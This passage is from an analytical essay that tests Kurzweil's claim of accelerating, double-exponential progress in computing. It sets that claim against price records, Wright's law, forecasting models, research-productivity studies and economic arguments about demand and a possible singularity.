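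Kurzweil's recent figures also depart from his formula. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. These figures are consistent if the period ends in 2023. The 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over those eighteen years, roughly twenty times as large. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares levels rather than growth and finds Kurzweil's data for 2023 two orders of magnitude below the 10^16 he had forecast.

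Kurzweil still maintains in the book that progress keeps accelerating. But its main graph, which covers 1939 to 2023, shows what he now calls a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a nearly constant doubling time. He also puts the gain in computing per dollar since 1959 at 1.6 trillion times. Combined with the gain since 2005, this roughly implies a doubling about every 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and every 16 months afterwards. That is some acceleration, but less than the formula gives for the same periods, from 18 months to 12.

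A plain exponential fits the period since 2000 much better. The formula's value for 2000 was realistic for a personal computer of the time. Between that value and the RTX 5090, computing per dollar doubled every 16 months at 4-bit precision and every 20 months at 32-bit precision, after inflation. Growth was slower than in the late 1990s. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level of 14.5 months, $1,000 would now buy five to eighty times as much computing as the card provides.

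The best defence of the double exponential is that recent trends cover too little time. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any measurement over a few years captures a single technology on its S-curve, and that the next technology will bring prices back to the long-run curve. On this view, anyone who extrapolated an ordinary exponential in the past century would have forecast too little improvement. The post projects a tenfold improvement by 2030 under exponential growth and about a thousandfold under the double exponential. Three years later, Kurzweil's formula gives a tenfold gain since 2023, while growth of 49 percent a year gives a little over threefold. A new technology could still close the gap, but it would have to improve on current chips by a factor of a hundred or more to reach the curve.

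### One large break in the 1940s

If computing per dollar has grown fairly steadily since 2000, the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart must come from earlier data. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus assembled a larger record of 253 devices, from hand calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one unit, roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty. He then estimated each machine's cost per unit of speed, including operating costs, and found that it fell about seven trillion-fold.

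Almost all of that fall came after the Second World War. The best machines of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times better than a skilled clerk. Nordhaus tested for a change in the trend and found that 1944 was the most likely year, though the data could not clearly distinguish it from the years around it. Computing was then moving from mechanical calculators to electronic computers with stored programs.

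He also estimated how fast the price fell in each decade. The table shows how long the price took to halve at his estimated rates, alongside the doubling time from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

| Period | Time for the price to halve, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | over a century | 49 months in 1900, 28 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months | 27 months |
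| 1955–1965 | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months | 19 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | 15 months |

Kurzweil's doubling time shrinks smoothly, but Nordhaus's estimates rise and fall abruptly. Progress slowed for three decades after the first computers, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish. It became more than three times as fast after 1985, then slowed again after 1995. Kurzweil wrote his essay just after the fastest decade in Nordhaus's series, when a doubling every year looked like the latest stage of a long acceleration. Over the six decades after 1945, the cost of computing halved about every 18 months on average, close to the pace since 2000.

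The 1940s break also explains much of the slow growth at the start of Kurzweil's chart, because his first period, 1910 to 1950, includes it. Nordhaus's rates imply that computing became about twelve times cheaper in those forty years, with nearly all of the drop after 1945. Kurzweil's doubling every three years would have made it ten thousand times cheaper. They chose different machines and counted costs differently, so their numbers need not match, but a gap this large leaves the early part of the curve very uncertain.

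In Nordhaus's data, the largest change of direction in a century and a half falls in the middle of the Second World War. This is evidence against a popular reading of the chart, found in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) by the venture investor Steve Jurvetson, that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term path of computing.

### Faster than exponential, but in what way?

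Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the acceleration statistically. They used six measures: data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, and the performance per dollar of each. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. The team kept only record-setting machines and fitted the curve

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

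where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the slope. When λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. A negative λ makes it hyperbolic. The team also allowed for the fact that machines built close together in time tend to lie on the same side of the trend, which a simple straight-line fit ignores. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so they rejected the plain exponential. The dates at which performance would become infinite were too uncertain to mean anything.

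Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with two other curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single break. They ranked the curves by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes every adjustable parameter, so that a more flexible curve does not automatically score better. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. They considered all these differences too small to decide between the curves.

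This result is weaker support for Kurzweil than the title suggests. Suppose a quantity hardly grows until 1944 and then doubles every 18 months. On a logarithmic plot, a smooth curve that bends upwards fits it better than a single straight line. Doubling times read off that curve appear to shrink every year, although the true doubling time changed only once. Extending the curve forward therefore predicts ever shorter doubling times, while extending a line with a single bend in 1944 predicts a constant one.

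The team had reservations about the broken line too. They thought it would probably predict badly, because a model that allows one unexplained break gives no reason to expect that another won't follow. They also quote Jurvetson's warning that people who choose where to cut a trend can make it support almost any story, which is why they estimated the break point from the data. Nordhaus found a second significant acceleration around 1985, so in 2007 a reader could reasonably have thought that growth was speeding up in steps. Growth has slowed since then, which has weakened that reading.

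### How far the measurements can be trusted

Charts like Kurzweil's show only machines that someone has chosen as the best. Jurvetson's later version, *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), shows a 10^21-fold improvement, an average of one doubling every 22 months. He notes that thousands of machines lie below the line, including everything Intel had made in the previous fifteen years. His recent points move from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips built for 8-bit neural networks, and the last point is a prediction for 2026. Plotting only the best machines is a sensible way to find the cheapest computing available, but it leaves out each technology as soon as it falls behind, and it can make a switch to a narrower kind of chip look like progress in computing generally.

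The choice of chip matters even among current products. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 40 percent as much computing as a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e. Epoch's average gives most weight to Nvidia's chips, whose prices include a high profit margin, but counts Google's at close to the cost of making them.

The tasks have also changed. The census tabulator at the start of Kurzweil's chart counted punched cards, about one every two seconds in an 1889 government test, but could not subtract, multiply or divide. Nordhaus treated multiplication as repeated addition for early machines that could only add. He considered only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented, and published estimates for the same early machine could differ threefold. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator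 in a Tokyo contest, taking 75 seconds on the addition problems to the operator's 120.

Nordhaus linked successive measures of computer speed through machines with known scores, then tested whether errors had built up. A colleague timed 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer. This direct test showed the computer to be 470 billion times as fast as a person, while the linked index gave 410 billion, so the index agreed well with the direct test for simple arithmetic. He thought the index probably understated progress, because earlier machines could not have performed many modern tasks at any price.

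That check does not resolve how to count operations on AI chips. In the LessWrong discussion, commenters objected that the post had compared unlike things. Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 83 trillion general-purpose 32-bit calculations per second. Its special circuits for neural networks reach 1,321 trillion at 8 bits, if half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The $1,600 card's computing per dollar therefore differs by a factor of about sixteen depending on which figure is used. Its successor, the RTX 5090, offers almost exactly the same 32-bit speed per dollar at list price, so the gain between these two cards came from other features, including 4-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit figures, which avoids mixing precisions but leaves out the gains AI developers get from lower precision.

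Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with standard tests of real programs. The speed at which an ordinary processor finishes one task began to improve more slowly around 2005, when clock speeds stalled. The number of tasks it completes in a given time kept growing at its old pace until about 2015, because chips contained more separate processors. The date of the slowdown thus depends on whether the user has one long job or many small ones. Coyle and Hampton found that GPUs and cloud computing had kept the overall price of computation falling rapidly, though less rapidly since the mid-2010s.

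Prices are as hard to define as speeds. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 chip cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809, so the price per calculation depends on which of the two the analyst counts. Official statistics try to correct for quality by putting a value on features such as memory and disk size. The US government's index for computers and peripherals fell by about 18 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, a halving time of nearly four years. Academic indexes for personal computers in the 1990s fell by 37 or 38 percent a year, a halving time of less than two years. Nordhaus found a fall of 58 percent a year for 1990 to 2002, a halving time of a little over one year. Epoch and Our World in Data count only the chip's purchase price, not electricity, cooling and buildings, whose costs do not fall nearly as fast.

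A tenfold error at either end of the record hardly affects the long-run average. Computing became trillions of times cheaper between 1945 and 2006, which is about forty doublings, and such an error adds or removes only three or four. A change in the growth rate is much harder to establish. A single decade contains about six doublings, so the same error could make steady growth look like a sharp acceleration or a near standstill. The evidence for exponential growth since the 1940s is therefore strong, but the evidence that the rate itself keeps rising was only ever suggestive, and hardware trends over the past quarter-century have not supported it.

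## Exponential trends in other technologies

Kurzweil treats the falling cost of computing as one case of a law that covers technologies "ranging from electronic to biological". If he is right, other products should improve in the same way, and their improvement should be predictable. Researchers have checked both predictions against price records for dozens of products, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer.

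### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. Wright's law is the general form of this finding: each doubling of cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed share. As a formula,

cost = B × (cumulative output)^(−w)

where B sets the starting level and w the speed of learning. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.80.

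Time does not appear in this formula, but cost can still fall at a steady rate over time. If cumulative output doubles every three years, the cost falls by 20 percent over each three-year period, or 7.2 percent a year, and after thirty years the product costs 11 percent of its original price. On a logarithmic plot against time, this is a straight line. Researchers call such a constant yearly percentage fall in the cost of any product a generalized Moore's law. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed how the two laws are related. If output grows at a rate g and cost falls at a rate m, then w = m/g.

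The laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes. If cumulative output in the example began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall 14 percent a year, while the generalized Moore's law would still predict 7.2 percent. If yearly production instead stayed flat, the next three doublings of cumulative output would take about four, nine and seventeen years, so Wright's law would predict that costs fall more and more slowly.

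Neither law establishes causation. Manufacturers may learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, but a lower price also attracts more buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) partly avoided this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War, when the government's needs rather than prices determined demand. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time.

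### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas that economists and engineers had proposed:

| Formula | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Generalized Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative output |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative output up to the previous year |
| Goddard | This year's output (economies of scale) |
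| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's output and earlier cumulative output |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative output |

They tested the formulas on 62 technologies with unbroken records of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They repeated this for every possible starting year and target year, which gave 37,745 forecast errors.

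Wright's law forecast best, with the generalized Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods, and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but forecast too erratically, as typically happens when too many parameters are fitted to a short record, so the team dropped it. The remaining formulas were all typically off by a factor of about 1.1 one year ahead, 1.5 ten years ahead and 3 twenty years ahead.

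The two leading formulas performed similarly because output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every product, so Sahal's relation held closely across the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found the same for 51 products. It explained that the two laws are hard to tell apart because Wright's law can forecast better only if growth in cumulative output fluctuates a great deal, and in practice that growth is smooth.

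Kurzweil's case has a gap because the price records fit two explanations. An exponential trend may continue because technological progress sustains itself, or only because the market has so far kept growing exponentially. Under Wright's law, the trend slows when the market becomes saturated.

### A forecast with its margin of error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted forecasts that came with reliable margins of error. They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

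y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock never wears off, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. Real errors were larger than this formula implies, so Farmer and Lafond let each shock partly carry over into the next year. With that change, the model matched the errors of more than 6,000 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead.

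Their example was the solar module, the finished panel without its installation. It cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and its price had fallen by about 10 percent a year for 33 years, with a K of 0.15. Putting these values into their full formula gives the following forecast in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median forecast per watt | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 |
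| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05–1.23 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 |

Even with 33 years of data, the forecast left a chance of about 5 percent that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Chinese manufacturers exported modules for roughly $0.10 per watt in 2025, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. This price was within the forecast range but less than a third of the median, partly because manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with both laws on six energy technologies. Every method in that comparison also tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

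### Exponential, but at very different rates

Bill Gates once called exponential improvement rare and said that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Nagy and colleagues quote him in order to disagree. Computing stands out for the speed of its improvement, but many other products follow a curve of the same shape. The rates that Farmer and Lafond estimated show how large the differences are:

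| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 17 years |
| Japanese beer | 3% | 23 years |
| American milk | 2% | 35 years |

Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured performance instead of cost, usually per dollar or per unit of volume or weight. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarizes their finding that 73 measures in 28 fields all improved exponentially, but at widely varying rates, such as about 3 percent a year for electric motors and about 65 percent for optical communication. Piston engines gained about 7 percent a year in power per dollar between 1896 and 1971, according to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement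 and innovation diffusion* (2017). In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) extended the survey to fields that cover 97 percent of American patents. They predicted each field's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network, rather than measuring performance. The fields with the fastest predicted rates were mostly based on software.

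Knowing that a technology improves exponentially therefore says little about how soon it will change anything. Milk becomes cheaper exponentially too.

Kurzweil's law also requires rates of improvement to rise. If they usually did, forecasts based on a product's past average rate would be too pessimistic, and older data would make them worse. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts became more accurate as they used longer histories, up to 16 years, which is what a constant rate would produce. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, actual progress was slightly slower than predicted. The records are too short to exclude a gradual acceleration, since under Kurzweil's own formula for computing, the doubling time shortens by only about a fifth in twenty years. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets and found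 some evidence for Kurzweil's view, as recent technologies improved faster than old ones.

Sood and colleagues, however, found that performance typically stood still for years and then jumped, and that a model of irregular steps and waits predicted it better than an exponential or an S-curve. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found the same pattern in 1.74 million records of electronic components. Across 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found 63 bursts in which the best products improved by more than about 26 percent in a year, and 49 of these bursts lasted a single year. They then tried to predict the jumps for 204 measures. Predictions based only on the past record of the best products were better than those that also used twenty facts about the products and manufacturers in each market.

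A technology can improve in jumps of irregular size and timing and still follow an exponential trend over decades, because the jumps can average out, as the shocks do in Farmer and Lafond's random walk. A flat stretch of a few years is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, and one large jump is weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

### Trends that continued, slowed and reversed

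A shortage of purified silicon pushed solar module prices up in the mid-2000s, but they then fell faster than before. The price of lithium-ion battery packs also fell despite a rise in 2022, from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or roughly 15 percent a year, according to BloombergNEF's yearly survey. Newer forecasts no longer assume that such trends will continue in every technology. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) uses estimates by Baumgärtner and Farmer in which solar electricity keeps getting cheaper exponentially, to between $3 and $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while wind power approaches a floor of about $35.

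The cost of DNA sequencing fell at three different rates over twenty years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in late 2007, halving about every 19 months. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost halved every five months, falling below $8,000 by late 2011. Over the next decade it halved only about every 33 months, reaching $525 in 2022.

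Farmer and Lafond's method, applied to sequencing in 2013, would have predicted a median cost of less than $3 for 2022, with a 95 percent range from a twentieth of a cent to about $14,000. The range is so wide because the same jump that produced the steep trend also produced very high volatility. The true figure falls within the range, but nearly any conceivable outcome would have.

Airliner speed stopped improving. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 970. Had that growth continued, airliners would now fly at some 26,000 kilometres an hour, close to orbital speed. The Boeing 787 cruises at about 900. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde, which flew at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, burned too much fuel for most airlines. Manufacturers instead cut the fuel that new airliners burned per passenger-kilometre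 by nearly half between 1968 and 2014.

Nuclear power became more expensive as the industry gained experience. Farmer and Lafond report that the real cost of electricity from new American plants rose two- or threefold, and that for decades expert forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. The British plant at Hinkley Point, which they listed as due in 2023, is now due around 2030 at nearly twice its original construction cost. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend.

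### The technologies missing from the records

Critics have long accused Kurzweil of choosing examples that fit his thesis. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, a post on LessWrong, objects that "plenty of technologies have violated his law" and that he does not mention them. The statistical studies are more careful, but they still have this selection problem.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, maize and gas-fired power stations. This was reasonable for a study of how improving technologies improve, but they judged each technology on its whole record, which a forecaster partway through could not have seen. Their error margins therefore apply to technologies that will keep improving, and a forecaster also has to account for the risk that a given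 technology will not.

Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on a product that stayed comparable throughout. Products that failed early or were discontinued have no such record. Most of the series in both studies are for industrial chemicals, and in Farmer and Lafond's data the chemical series end around 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the price of the raw materials.

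### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so it would help to know where a trend will level off. The obvious method is to fit an S-curve to the data and read off its limit. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails. In a logistic curve, the growth rate is

k × (1 − y/L)

where k is the initial rate, y the current level and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1. Early data therefore give a good estimate of k and almost no information about L.

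Random noise makes a slowdown much harder to detect. Take a technology that doubles every two years and has reached 5 percent of its ceiling. Its annual growth rate, measured in natural logarithms, has dropped by only a twentieth, from 0.347 to 0.329. If yearly shocks are as large as those in solar prices, an observer would need about 75 years of data at that rate just to shrink the margin of error to the size of the drop, but the technology would be near its ceiling within a decade or so.

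Perfect data would not solve the problem either, because not every S-curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow exponentially until halfway to the ceiling and only then slow. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so no number of measurements could distinguish them. Real technologies can behave like this if, for example, a product's early adopters differ from later ones.

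Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to expect growth to slow soon. A paper from July 2020 predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October and infect 14 million people in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Forecasts of a peak in world oil production have failed repeatedly since the 1950s. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, attributes part of this bias to the fitting procedure, which tends to produce the earliest and lowest ceiling the data allow.

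Neither enthusiasts who point to a straight line on a logarithmic plot nor sceptics who fit an S-curve can tell from the curve alone how close a technology is to its limit. Better evidence comes from physical constraints, such as the spacing of atoms in a chip or the drag on an aircraft near the speed of sound.

### Whether a new technology always takes over

Replying to a critic in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil called the succession of computing technologies a "cascade of S-curves".

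Such a cascade is exponential only if new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each improves on the last by the same factor. If each technology can improve on its predecessor a thousandfold and a new one arrives every twenty years, performance doubles every two years on average. If successors arrive every forty years, the doubling time is four years. If they arrive every twenty years but each improves on the last only tenfold, it is six years.

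Real successions are less orderly than that. Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies in 2005 and found that rival technologies could overtake each other several times or never. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes research by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner on why some new technologies replace old ones quickly while others take decades. They looked beyond the competing products to the other technologies and businesses each depends on.

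It is also unclear what counts as one paradigm or S-curve. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* divides the growth of transistor density on Intel's chips into six waves, each with a rapid rise of at least tenfold followed by several years of almost no growth. All six fall within what Kurzweil counts as a single paradigm. If an analyst can treat any renewed growth as the start of another S-curve, the cascade of S-curves describes past growth well but rules out very little about future growth.

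The record of successful replacements refutes the argument that progress in computing must end because one method has reached its limit, which would have been wrong about relays and vacuum tubes. It does not establish that a replacement always comes, because even if each replacement had only a 47 percent chance of succeeding, four in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty.

Selection weakens the inference further. If sixteen industries each need a new technology four times, with an even chance of getting it each time, then on average one of them will succeed all four times. People will write about that industry because its history looks like a law of unbroken exponential growth, but its chance of succeeding a fifth time will still be one in two.

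A more informative question is whether a successor already works, as the transistor did when vacuum tubes reached their limits. In 2000 Kurzweil said at least twenty technologies were waiting to replace the integrated circuit. In 2026 practically every computer in commercial use, including those that train AI, still runs on silicon integrated circuits.

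## Research effort, demand and economic growth

Chip makers kept up their steady doublings by hiring more and more researchers. If better tools speed up progress, as Kurzweil's law holds, each doubling should have taken less work than the last. Price and performance records cannot test this because they leave out the work involved. They also do not show whether cheaper computing made the rest of the economy grow faster.

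### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with research effort in several industries. They define research productivity as the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. For chips, the rate of improvement hardly changed, because density kept doubling about every two years. To measure effort, they divided the total research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This gives an "effective number of researchers", which counts spending on laboratory equipment as if it had paid for more staff.

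Research effort on computer chips was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. Chip density was still growing at the same percentage rate as before, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. It fell by nearly 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

Each doubling of density therefore took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, the first doubling would have taken two years, the second 2.3 years and the tenth nearly seven. By 2014 density would have doubled about ten times instead of 21, increasing a thousandfold rather than two or three millionfold. The slowdown would have been milder than this if large research teams duplicate some of each other's work.

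Engineers in 2014 had much better computers and design software than their predecessors in 1971, yet each contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The tools surely helped, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved. Measured in transistors, each researcher achieved far more in 2014, because a doubling then added about a million times as many transistors per chip as a doubling in 1971. But exponential growth requires the same percentage gain each year, and that gain took more research effort over time.

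Bloom and his co-authors looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They preferred to study single products because research across the whole economy spreads over an ever wider range of goods, which makes the effort behind each one hard to see. American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew fairly steadily, while research on maize and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5 percent a year. For medicine, they compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of publications and clinical trials, and found a similar decline. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. According to Nintil, a blog that reviewed the paper critically, Böing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and also found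 a decline.

The chip figure probably overstates the decline somewhat. Chip companies also pay researchers to cut power use and design new kinds of products, which transistor density doesn't measure. But that work would change the conclusion only if it accounted for most of the growth in research.

An earlier summary of Bloom and colleagues' work attributes exponential growth to large increases in research effort, which offset falling research productivity. This fits Kurzweil's point that success attracts more resources, but the number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the working population indefinitely. Giving human researchers better tools did not by itself speed up progress.

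### Machines as researchers

AI systems could also do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that global research effort is growing by less than 5 percent a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI and human cognitive labour are of similar size, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI labour.

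This could happen suddenly. Suppose AI supplies 1 percent of all research effort, its contribution grows tenfold a year, and human effort stays constant. Total effort then rises by 9 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and more than 450 percent in the third.

The chip figures support this reply. Each doubling of density required only 14 percent more research effort than the last. If machines did the research, and each doubling let the same budget buy twice as much machine labour, the supply of research effort would grow much faster than the need for it, and progress would accelerate. Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, treats the change from "human-bound" to autonomous innovation as a turning point in economic history.

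However, the calculation assumes that machines can do the whole job and that research consists only of thinking. Chip research also needs factories, test wafers and costly lithography machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive.

### Half the price, twice the use

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, the economy may not grow faster. The economist John Quiggin raised this problem when he reviewed *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law deserved serious attention. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he asked what a thousandfold improvement in computing over twenty years would do. Computers might keep doing much the same jobs at almost no cost, in which case computing would stop contributing to growth. Or digital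 technology might take over one activity after another, as it had in photography and music, and each would then improve as fast as computers do. He wrote that technical progress in communications ran at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then jumped to 70 percent around 1990.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is one, people use twice as much computing when its price halves, so total spending on it and its share of the economy stay the same. The share shrinks if use less than doubles and grows if use more than doubles.

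The table shows this for an economy that initially spends 5 percent of its income on computing, with the price of computing halving every two years for twenty years. The last column gives computing's contribution to growth, which is its final share of income multiplied by its rate of improvement, about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding.

| Elasticity | Rise in use at each halving | Share after 20 years | Contribution to yearly growth |
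|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×1.41 | 0.2% | 0.06 points |
| 0.9 | ×1.87 | 2.6% | 0.9 points |
| 1.0 | ×2 | 5% | 1.7 points |
| 1.1 | ×2.14 | 9.5% | 3.3 points |
| 1.5 | ×2.83 | 63% | 22 points |

The technology improves at the same rate in every row. With an elasticity of 0.5, it has almost no effect on growth by the end, and with 1.5 it dominates the economy. Growth is roughly steady only when the elasticity is close to one, which is why Quiggin called the situation a "knife-edge".

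He also suggested why the elasticity might stay near one. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement in quality may require several times as much computing as the last. If the benefit of C units of computing is a × ln(C), every doubling brings the same gain, and the last unit is worth a/C. A buyer keeps buying until that value equals the price p, so total spending, p × C, stays at a however cheap computing becomes.

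Chip sales fit a price elasticity of demand near one surprisingly well. They were about 0.6 percent of world output in 2000 and 0.7 percent in 2025, while computing per dollar improved more than ten-thousandfold. If nothing else had affected demand, these figures would imply an elasticity of less than 1.02. One of Quiggin's readers objected in 2005 that the elasticity had to be above one because computing had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones. This was probably true in the early decades, when computing started from almost nothing. Quiggin put the elasticity a little above one.

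He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* and in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction on AI. The price of a token, the fragment of text that AI companies charge for, is falling steeply and use is growing fast. He asks whether use will grow fast enough to produce the revenue that data centre owners expect. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case investors will lose most of the money they put into data centres, but he adds that "no one can tell for sure".

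Investment so far suggests the opposite. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. AI chips deliver about 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, so twice the spending would buy roughly three times as much computing. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the price elasticity of demand for computing is about 2.7.

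That figure is too high to be a reliable measure of demand, because AI models also became more useful, which raises demand at any price, and because the companies are buying ahead of future sales. Wachter and Wachter conclude that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match their spending. The spending is good evidence of what well-informed companies believe, but it does not yet show what their customers will pay for.

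### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus, who had compiled the long record of computing costs, devised tests of the same concern. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; final version 2021) distinguishes two ways fast progress in computing could speed up the whole economy.

Technological progress can affect economic growth through demand, as in Quiggin's argument. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. The goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology gained share throughout the period, but he found no consistent sign of elastic demand within that group either. Even elastic demand would have a limited effect, since total growth could approach the growth rate of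 the fastest sector but never exceed it.

The other route runs through supply and has no such limit. Nordhaus imagines an economy with two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. The key number is the elasticity of substitution between them. It is above one if, when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the number of machines per worker by more than 1 percent. Four steps then follow:

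1. Firms spend a growing share of their budgets on machines, until labour hardly limits output any more.
2. Output becomes proportional to the number of machines multiplied by their productivity.
3. Owners invest a fixed share of output in new machines, so the more productive the machines are, the faster their number grows.
4. Productivity rises exponentially, so the growth rate of the economy rises exponentially too.

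This is double-exponential growth, the pattern Kurzweil claimed for computing, and it arises here even though the technology improves at a constant rate. Robin Hanson pointed this out in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. In Nordhaus's simulation, where machine productivity rises by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 percent a year, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

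*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a newer model with an even more extreme result. Production generates data that make machines more productive, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Unlike Nordhaus's version, this model does not require capital and labour to be good substitutes at the start.

Nordhaus derived six signs that an economy on the supply route should display, and checked them against American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015:

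| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data show | Result |
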